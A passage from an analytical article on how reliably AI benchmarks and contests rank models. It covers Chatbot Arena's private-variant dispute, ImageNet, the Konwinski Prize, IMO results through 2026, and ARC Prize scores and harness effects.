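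Contest organisers could introduce errors in the same way, by selecting questions that models fail. A question with a wrong official answer looks very hard because good models fail it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong answers and current models solve 80% of the sound ones. If the organisers keep only the questions that models fail, they keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, and the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. The olympiad's task authors would face this risk if they aimed for tasks that current models mostly fail.

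*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors from GSM8K and other older tests reappear in later benchmarks built on them, sometimes in many generated variants of the same question. Scores on two such benchmarks can then agree partly because the benchmarks contain the same errors.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, doesn't use an answer key. It is the leaderboard of the LM Arena website, where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with a method called the Bradley–Terry model. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

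chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

where A and B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means about 52%. New prompts arrive all the time, so contamination is less of a concern than on a fixed test.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could test model variants privately and see the scores without having to publish them. The researchers examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models, and collected a further sample of votes between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names. Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10.

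Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to measure how much a developer could gain by luck from publishing only its best score. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

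LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The site's operators say that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that they published this policy in March 2024, and that the identical copies' scores differ by no more than ordinary noise. The last point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because noise gives an advantage to any developer that can keep the better of two scores.

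The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage from testing multiple variants. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

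A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 independent scores is on average 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, above the true value. The gain is larger with fewer votes. The margin of 20 points on the identical copies implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 copies would score about 20 points too high.

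A gain of 50 or 100 points requires variants that really differ. The developer has then found a version that voters like better, which LMArena calls "a good thing". It is good for the developer's users if they want what Arena's voters want. But a rival that submitted only one version had no chance to make the same choice, so the ranking partly measures how much each company used the site. Fresh votes after release gradually remove the luck from a score, but not this advantage.

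A developer might also release a different model from the one that voters tried. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena turned out to be a version customised to please human judges. LMArena added the public version to its site and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues also argue that some companies get far more data from the site than others. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena replies that open models took part in 40.9% of votes, not the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. But Singh and colleagues count open-weight and fully open-source models separately, and the two groups' combined share is 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

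To find out whether this data helps, they trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena rightly points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. But rankings on ArenaHard and the Arena normally agree closely, so an advantage on the Arena is plausible, though the experiment didn't measure it.

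Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Both sides nevertheless agree that developers could test many variants privately, and Arena has since changed its rules. In May 2025, LMArena began to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel (LMArena, 2025). The score stayed provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026, the provisional label applied to every model with votes from before its release (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A developer that wants an early listing must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. The table compares the paper's five recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

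| Recommendation in 2025 | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers still receive private scores, and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No equal shares; Arena may retire models that are unavailable, superseded, or both worse and dearer than rivals |
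| Show visitors the models whose scores are least certain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments; the calculation corrects for unequal exposure |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has dealt with much of the luck and made its records more open, but companies can still choose among many private attempts. Arena also keeps changing its scoring. In October 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a new way to calculate one of the scores on its leaderboard for AI agents, because the old rules had sometimes counted correct actions as failures. Such repairs improve the leaderboard but make it harder to compare an old screenshot with the current table.

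### What a sealed contest might fix

In principle, the rules of a sealed yearly contest would prevent selective reporting, memorised questions and publishing only the best of 27 attempts. A developer could still test many variants privately and enter the best, but it would have to choose without knowing how they scored on the contest's tasks.

Sealing a test wouldn't correct errors in its answer key, and might make them harder to find. A third of the new problems that Scale's writers drafted for GSM1k failed a check by a second solver, even though they were school arithmetic. An olympiad committee would write much harder questions, and few people would be allowed to see them.

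None of these studies compared an open test with a sealed contest. To do so directly, researchers could score the same models on public benchmarks, on a live leaderboard and in a sealed contest within the same few weeks. They would then test the models on new, varied tasks that none of the three had used, and see which ranking best predicted the results. If public scores predicted the leading models' results nearly as well as the contest did, which GSM1k's results for 2024 suggest is possible, the contest's cost and delay would need another justification, such as catching the few developers whose scores are badly inflated.

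## What past competitions recorded, from ImageNet to the mathematical olympiads

Nobody seems to have run such a comparison, but past contests have used many of the rules that a sealed exam would need. Their records show how those rules worked in practice and how much depended on who entered.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, researchers used part of it for a yearly image-recognition contest. All the teams trained their programs on the same set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored them on the same test images. In the main task, a program made five guesses about each picture and failed only if none matched the official label.

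| Year | Winning program | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | No deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2011 | No deep learning | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The 2011 figure comes from *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) and the others from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

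In the first two years of the ImageNet contest, nobody entered a program that used deep learning, meaning a neural network with many layers. One team did in 2012, and its program, AlexNet, beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, later said that until the 2012 contest, most researchers in the field had "largely forsaken" the type of network AlexNet used. The result was probably so persuasive because all the teams had the same training images, so nobody could attribute AlexNet's lead to better data.

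The organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), explains why they thought results from different years were comparable. The exact categories changed early on, but the number of categories and images stayed the same, and from 2012 the data didn't change. The fall in the winning classification error from 16.4% to 6.7% between 2012 and 2014 was therefore real progress on one test. On a related task, in which programs also had to show where the object was, the winning error fell much more slowly over the same two years, from 33.5% to 25.3%. The best-known result therefore made computer vision as a whole look better than it was.

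The ranking of ImageNet programs held up when researchers tried them on new images, even though years of reuse might have made the test unreliable.

A yearly contest was frequent enough for ImageNet's rate of progress. The winning error halved about every 23 months on average between 2010 and 2017, and about every 16 months in the fastest period, from 2012 to 2015. During an average 7-month wait for results, the best error would have fallen by a fifth to a quarter, for example from 6.7% to between 5.0% and 5.4%. METR's time horizons, which measure something different, now double every 3.6 months. ImageNet's entrants were also mostly research groups that built programs for this kind of task, and new general-purpose models did not keep appearing between contests.

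Teams also didn't have to wait for the next contest to get a score. The organisers kept a test server open all year, with a limit of two submissions a week. In June 2015 they announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. Baidu had reported an error of 4.58%, slightly lower than Google's 4.82%. The organisers asked the team not to submit for a year.

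Luck could account for part of Baidu's lead of 0.24 points. The test had 100,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 points. If 200 programs were equally good and their chance errors were independent, the best would look about 0.18 points better than it was, compared with about 0.15 points for the best of the 48 permitted attempts. The real gains would probably be smaller, because successive versions of one program mostly make the same mistakes. The limit on attempts therefore did little to reduce the effect of luck. It was more useful for slowing down a team that adjusted its program after every score and so gradually learned about the hidden labels.

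The main task eventually became too easy. A trained person gets about 5% of the pictures wrong, though this figure is rough because it comes mainly from one researcher who had practised on the categories. In 2015 ResNet became the first winner to do better. By 2017 the winning error was less than half the human rate, and the organisers retired the task.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

Deep learning's success at ImageNet didn't carry over to every contest. Cohn reports that by 2019 no deep-learning program had reached the semi-final of AIBIRDS, a yearly contest in which programs play the video game Angry Birds. A program has to interpret the image, plan its shots and predict how objects will fall, without knowing all the physical details of the game. ImageNet tested only image interpretation, so nobody could have predicted the AIBIRDS result from its rankings.

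The Animal-AI Olympics, held in 2019, deliberately tested a wider range of abilities. Researchers from Cambridge University, Imperial College London and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence organised it, using tasks first developed for animals. One aim was to compare programs with several animal species. The contest had over 60 entries, according to GoodAI, a company that supported it.

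The tests fell into ten categories, including obstacles, spatial reasoning, numerosity (telling larger numbers of things from smaller ones) and causal reasoning. Another was object permanence, the knowledge that something still exists when it is out of sight. In a typical test, food disappears behind a wall and the animal has to look for it there.

Entrants had the name and a short description of each category, but they didn't see the tests. While the contest was open, they could run their programs on 300 representative problems. They got back only a score for each category, so a team could learn that its program was bad at numerosity but not which problems it had failed.

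This is a compromise between an ordinary shared task and the fully hidden task types that *LLM Olympiad* proposes. A team that knew the test covered object permanence could build practice problems with walls and hidden food. But it couldn't know how the organisers would arrange the walls and food, and it had to prepare for ten such categories.

The design also kept capable programs from failing because of an unfamiliar format. All the tests took place in the same simulated arena with the same controls, so the organisers could invent new situations without changing the format of a program's inputs or outputs. A language-model contest could do something similar by putting every task into one simple text format, although that would rule out some kinds of task.

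Scores for separate categories are useful, but they need many problems to be precise. If the 300 problems were evenly divided, each category had 30, and the category score of a program that solved half of them would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The margin for all 300 would be about 6 points. The overall ranking was much more precise than the profile of a program's strengths, even before allowing for the choice of categories.

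A program called Trrrrr came first, Ironbar second and Sirius third. The organisers also gave prizes in individual categories, which let them recognise a program that was unusually good at one thing without treating it as the best overall.

The contest showed that organisers can attract dozens of teams to a broad test whose contents they mostly withhold. *LLM Olympiad* has yet to show this for language models. But the test was broad only within one environment. Entrants built programs to move around an arena, and a high score didn't show whether a program could translate a sentence or repair software. Today's general-purpose models suit this kind of contest better because their developers didn't build them for a single environment.

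### The Konwinski Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wanted to know how well AI systems write software "when they can't cheat". In December 2024, he offered $1 million for the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a new version of SWE-bench (Konwinski, 2024, *Konwinski Prize*). SWE-bench is a public test built from real GitHub issues, which are reports of faults or requests for features in software projects. The AI system has to change the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works.

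Because SWE-bench's issues are public, models may have trained on them and on the programmers' solutions. This is a common problem. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets in detail.

Konwinski's contest, which Kaggle hosted, closed its first round to new entries on 12 March 2025. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, reported that 616 teams had entered. The organisers then collected GitHub issues posted after the deadline, and planned to announce the first winners on 11 June. Entries stayed frozen for those three months, so no team could have trained on the test issues.

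*A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* reports a best score of 7.5%. At the time, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of issues that people had checked, was 75%. All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results* gives the top score on the full SWE-bench as 34%. The tenfold difference between 7.5% and 75% may not be due to contamination alone, because the two tests differed in several other ways.

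| | Konwinski Prize, first round | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Posted after the entries were final | Public since 2024 or earlier |
| Selection | New issues from GitHub | Issues that people had checked for faults |
| Models | Had to run offline, which excluded closed models | Any |
| Computing power | Limited | No common limit |
| Top score | 7.5% | 75% |

Konwinski said the limits favoured smaller, open models, and he liked this because it "levels the playing field". The limits may have done that among the entrants, but they also kept the strongest models of the time out of the contest. Nobody can tell from the two top scores how much of the 67.5-point gap comes from the models and how much from the issues.

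If the winning entry would have scored 25% on SWE-bench Verified, weaker models and tighter limits would account for 50 points of the gap and the new issues for 17.5. If it would have scored 60%, the models and limits would account for only 15 points and the new issues for 52.5. The new issues may also have been harder, so contamination wouldn't necessarily account for their whole share. The difference between 75% and 34% on the two versions of SWE-bench shows how much the selection of issues can matter when all of them are public.

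Konwinski was also unsure whether the cause was contamination or the difficulty of collecting new issues. To find out, researchers could have run the winning entry on the old issues and a frontier model on the new ones, under the same computing limits. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that test "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another. This makes it more likely that contamination raised some scores in 2025, but it doesn't show by how much.

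Collecting the test after the freeze also delays the results. If a yearly contest needs three months to gather its questions and no time for scoring, the average delay rises from 7 months to 9 and the longest from 13 to 15. Organisers could collect fewer questions and finish sooner, but the scores would be less precise.

The $1 million prize requires a score of 90%, an absolute standard of the kind Shieber recommends. Shieber also says a prize's goal should be beyond the current state of the art but not impossibly far, and 90% looks very far from the best score of 7.5%. Konwinski wrote in March 2025 that a second phase was in preparation. No results from a later round seem to have appeared since, so the contest has produced one good measurement but doesn't show whether systems have improved.

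### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

AI companies can test their systems on an exam written for people instead of commissioning new questions. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth 7 points each. Contestants write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Experts write the problems and keep them secret until the exam, and AI systems' scores can be compared with those of hundreds of strong students.

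Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. They took much longer than the students, up to three days for some problems, and people first translated the questions into a formal language that a computer can check.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Google DeepMind was one of the first companies to have its results officially graded by the IMO's coordinators, who used the same criteria as for the students (Google DeepMind, 2025).

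OpenAI also reported 35 points but hadn't entered the contest, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The company gave an experimental model the same problems under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Willison, three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. Both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

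OpenAI's arrangement was reasonable, but the company chose the graders itself and could have withheld a poor result. Even the official grading covered only the proofs. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power the models had used or whether people had been involved.

OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, three days after the second exam session, and Google followed on 21 July. The organisers had asked companies to wait until 28 July, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). According to the same report, OpenAI didn't plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. The delay from release to result was therefore negative, because the public knew the score long before anyone outside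 the company could use the model.

An early result is useful to someone who wants to know what is coming, but less so to a customer, because the product may differ from the model that took the exam. On 1 August 2025, Google released a faster variant of Deep Think to subscribers. By Google's own evaluation, it reached only bronze level on the same IMO problems.

The best evidence on publicly available models came from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics contests. It gave the six problems to several of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. With four attempts at each problem, Gemini solved one of medium difficulty and got substantial partial credit on two easier ones, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*. MathArena thought the gaps in those two proofs were fairly small.

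Epoch AI argues that this makes the gold medals less informative. If released models could already get part of the way on the medium problems, then solving them was only a modest advance, and the experimental models failed the one really hard problem. This is fair, but getting nearly complete proofs in four attempts is still far from writing complete proofs for five of the six problems. A contest with only six problems can separate the models only if one of the problems happens to be at the right difficulty.

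Programming contests also involved a mix of released and unreleased models. At the ICPC World Finals for university teams in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and Google's solved ten, while the best student team solved eleven. The contest's automatic tests marked the programs, so no one disputed the grading. OpenAI's system combined an unreleased model with GPT-5, which had been released weeks earlier, in August, and produced eleven of the twelve solutions.

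### The 2026 olympiad and the tests that followed

Students sat the 2026 IMO in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). By 22 July, two Chinese companies had announced full marks, Huawei for Celia and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote) for dots-note-3.0, which was still in beta. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of three models in its family and reports that the company promised to release it openly "in the near future".

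The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to return their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help during the test and that the organisers graded its proofs. Safeguards against outside help were weaker for the companies than for the students, who worked in a supervised hall.

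Outsiders soon tried other models on the same problems. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported that four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, had each scored 42 out of 42. Das concluded that "the frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math."

Cline, a company that makes a coding tool, reported a more detailed test in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). It ran eight released models inside that tool. Two AI models graded each proof with its author hidden, and a third settled disagreements.

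| Model | Score out of 42 | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had been public for six days when students sat the first paper of the IMO. A model released shortly before such a contest can have a score on new problems within weeks, even if its developer doesn't enter it. This isn't possible for a model released in August, because the IMO's questions and solutions are widely available online by then.

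Cline scored the models generously. It ran each one several times and kept the best mark on each problem, which no student can do. If a model is equally likely to earn 7 out of 7 or nothing on each attempt at a problem, its average mark is 3.5, but the best of four attempts averages about 6.6. DeepSeek V4 Flash was one point above the gold cutoff of 29, so it could easily have missed gold with stricter grading or a single attempt. The advertised cost of 12 cents also leaves out the other attempts.

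The two outside tests produced different scores for one model. Das gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 full marks, while Cline gave it 35, even after choosing its best attempts. Different prompts, settings or graders could explain the gap. Quick outside tests work well for showing that a model is roughly at gold level, but they can't establish a difference of a few points.

The students' scores also allow a rough comparison between the two years. The gold cutoff, which about 8% of contestants reach, fell from 35 in 2025 to 29 in 2026, so the later paper was probably harder for most of them. It wasn't harder in every way, since seven students got full marks, compared with five the year before. The best AI score rose from 35 to 42. Comparing students' scores serves the same purpose as re-running old programs on new tasks, but it is an imperfect substitute because a problem that is hard for students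 may be easy for a model.

Several systems now score at or near the maximum of 42 points on the IMO, so it can no longer rank the leading models. ImageNet's main task remained useful for comparing systems until 2017, five years after AlexNet. At the IMO, AI systems went from their first gold medals to full marks in one year.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad prize

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize uses similar problems but allows only open models in its contests, which run on Kaggle. Its third round, open in late 2025, had 50 problems and limited models to roughly the size of a compressed version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a post on a forum for users of the proof language Lean, reported on 1 December that one entry had already solved 38. First place was worth $270,000, and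 a score of 47 would earn about $1.6 million.

The poster suspected that the organisers had made the last five or ten problems very hard. If so, going from 38 to 47 would take much more progress than a gain of nine problems normally would. Top entries also take longer to reach full marks in a contest with a few very hard problems.

In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a new contest with even tighter rules. Entrants may build only on OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, three families of models whose developers publish the training data as well as the finished models. The contest has six problems in the style of the IMO, and experts grade the proofs.

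Access to the training data, which open weights alone don't provide, lets the organisers search for a contest problem or a close copy of it, and lets other researchers repeat the search. Both groups can also see what kinds of practice material a model had, which is harder to judge from its answers. This makes the contest a good place to study which training methods improve mathematical reasoning.

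It provides very little information about the best models available. Entrants couldn't use DeepSeek V4 Flash, although anyone can download it, or any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The IMO, by contrast, lets companies bring unreleased systems, but it has to accept much of what they say about how those systems worked.

### Systems that did not enter

A winning score shows that at least one system could reach that level under the competition's rules by that date. When the rules stay fixed for years, as ImageNet's did from 2012, successive winning scores are strong evidence of progress. The AI results at the IMO are weaker evidence because the conditions changed along with the models. In 2024, Google's systems had days to work on questions that had been translated into formal language for them, while in 2025 its model worked without the extra time or the translation. The rise from 28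 points to 35 therefore probably understates the improvement.

Even with fixed rules, a competition measures only the methods that people enter. The best error rate at ImageNet was 25.8% in 2011, and it fell by more than nine points the next year, when the contest tested a deep-learning program for the first time. From the earlier results, a reader might have expected only another gain of two or three points.

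The announcements from Shanghai could have misled readers about companies in the same way. On 22 July 2026, the only developers known to have full marks were Chinese, so a reader might have concluded that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in mathematics. Within weeks, tests by Das and Cline showed that released American models could score 41 or 42 on the same problems. Das and Cline could run these tests only because the models were public. When the developer of an unreleased model stays out of a contest, or enters and doesn't publish the score, outsiders can't test the model themselves.

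## ARC Prize 2024–2026: a yearly contest beside a leaderboard tested at release

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a yearly contest and also tests commercial models at release, listing their scores on a leaderboard. The contest admits only programs that run without internet access, which excludes the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the leaderboard covers. The foundation's records from 2024 to 2026 allow a nearly direct comparison of the two, because the foundation wrote the tasks for both, although the test sets, budgets and rules differ.

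### The puzzles and the games

François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation with Mike Knoop, published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle usually has about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by mirroring a shape and changing its colour. The test taker has two attempts to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and produce the whole answer.

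The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each has its own rule, so it should be impossible to prepare for any of them in advance. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses harder rules, some with several steps. People take about five minutes on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with half a minute for ARC-AGI-1. Every puzzle in the set was solved by at least two members of the public.

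ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player must discover what the keys do and how to win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

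The score depends on the number of moves. If a good first-time human player needs h moves for a level and the AI system needs a, then

level score = (h/a)²

with a cap for systems that do better than the human. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. Suppose a system plays a game with five levels. It matches the human on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many moves on level 3, and never finishes level 4. It earns 1 + 2 + 3 × ¼ = 3.75 points out of 15, or 25%. On ARC-AGI-2, 25% means roughly a quarter of the puzzles solved. On ARC-AGI-3, it could also mean that a system finished every level with twice as many moves as the human.

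### Three test sets and two budgets

| Test set | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Several hundred puzzles | 25 games | Practice and demonstration |
| Semi-private | 120 puzzles | 55 games | Scoring commercial models |
| Private | 120 puzzles | 55 games | Final contest scores |

Developers of closed models receive the semi-private sets, so the foundation accepts a small risk that these will leak. It keeps the private sets for programs that run offline. For ARC-AGI-2, it also uses the semi-private puzzles for provisional scores during the contest. Under Kaggle's rule of thumb, both semi-private sets counted as leaked once they were first used in a commercial test.

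Budgets differ even more. Contest programs get $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that in 2026 an entry had twelve hours on four graphics processors for the puzzles and nine hours on one larger processor for the games. Testing a commercial model can cost thousands of dollars.

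### The two records side by side

The table lists the main dates and the best scores on each track. Contest scores are final private scores, except for the preview.

| Date | Contest for open, offline systems | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1: 53.5% | OpenAI's o3 sets a record on ARC-AGI-1 |
| 26 March 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 contest opens | |
| 19 August 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 preview ends; best score 12.58% on three hidden games | |
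| 3 November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 entries close | |
| 5 December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2: 24.03% | ARC-AGI-2: Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6%; Gemini 3 Pro with added software, 54% |
| 25 March 2026 | Contests open for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-3: Claude Opus 4.6, 0.50% |
| 1 May 2026 | | ARC-AGI-3: GPT-5.5, 0.43%; Claude Opus 4.7, 0.18% |
| 30 June 2026 | First milestone for ARC-AGI-3 | |
| July 2026 | | ARC-AGI-3: GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% |
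| 3 September 2026 | | ARC-AGI-3: GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 30 September 2026 | Second milestone for ARC-AGI-3 | |
| 2 November 2026 | Entries close | |
| 4 December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2: 91.25%; ARC-AGI-3: 72.56% | ARC-AGI-3: GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% or 100%, depending on the harness |

The 2026 contest dates come from ARC Prize, and the May scores from Kamradt (2026), in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

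The 2024 contest attracted 1,430 teams, and none reached the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". In the same month, Chollet announced a breakthrough score by o3, a commercial model that the contest's rules would have excluded. The unclaimed prize was good evidence only of what open systems could do within the contest's limits.

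The 2025 contest had 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The winner, NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, scored 24.03% on the private puzzles at $0.20 each. ARC Prize (2025) published results for commercial systems on the same day. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself at $0.81, and 54% at about $30 inside software from the company Poetiq, which had the model check and revise its answers.

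Opus 4.5 was probably better than the contest winner. It scored 13.6 percentage points higher, but the margin of error is about 12 points because the two scores come from different sets of 120 puzzles. It also cost eleven times as much per puzzle and would have exceeded the contest's budget.

Provisional contest scores were a rough guide to the final ones. Giotto.ai is first with 27.08% on ARC Prize's list of 2025 high scores, which apparently comes from the leaderboard that ran during the contest, but it isn't among the five prize winners. One possible reason is the requirement to publish code, which in 2026, at least, a team had to meet before receiving an official private score. Guillermo Barbadillo's score fell from 11.94% on that list to 6.53% in the final results, a difference of six or seven puzzles.

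The latest results, for 2026, come from press reports. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. Faisal also reports that the company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The two contests together had 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, though a team that entered both may be counted twice.

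Faisal's claim that the result ends a format that began in 2024 is true only of the puzzle contest. The ARC Prize Foundation had said in the spring that 2026 would be the last year for ARC-AGI-2. The game contest continues, because nobody won its $700,000 prize for a score of 100%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* carries an unclaimed prize over to the next year. The foundation is also developing ARC-AGI-4 and plans to launch it in early 2027.

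### How far the contest lagged behind

In both years, the final results came 32 days after entries closed. The average wait for a newly released model would therefore be about seven months, and the longest about thirteen months, as in the earlier calculation for a typical yearly contest.

Two models released in autumn 2025 show how long a yearly contest can delay results. Google released Gemini 3 Pro 15 days after the 2025 contest closed, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days after that. Even if the rules had allowed closed models, neither could have entered until the 2026 contest, whose results would have come out on 4 December 2026, more than a year after both releases. The leaderboard had scores for both within 17 days.

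Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply during such a wait. When it launched in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.50%, and by early September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare developers. The contest's first final result for the games came three months later. In November 2026, the final contest results still included nothing for ARC-AGI-3, and their best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%. The live contest leaderboards provided some of the missing information, but only for open systems.

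It is harder to determine how long the open systems took to catch up on ARC-AGI-2, because the exact date of the first commercial score above 85% is unclear. It must have come after 5 December 2025, when the best score the foundation had verified was 54%. The contest entries that passed 85% were final on 2 November 2026, so the open systems were at most eleven months behind at that threshold, or twelve if the lag is measured to the announcement of the results. The lag may have been shorter, since a team could have reached 85% well before the deadline.

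These lags have different causes. A contest could shorten the wait for newly released models by holding more rounds, but that wouldn't make a program on a small budget as capable as a commercial model that costs more to run. When the foundation published both sets of results on the same day in December 2025, the commercial scores were still higher.

### One model, four scores

The problem with fast results is that the conditions vary. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and had at least four scores on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the month.

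| Games | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | Official harness | 7.8% |
| Public | Official harness | 13.3% |
| Public | OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed | 38.3% |
| Public | Schema, a harness by outside researchers | 95.4% |

OpenAI explained the third score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described the two changes in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol had access to its past moves and short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including what Sol had observed early in the game.

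OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and compressed old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. The score almost tripled, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Neither change gave the model a hint about any particular game.

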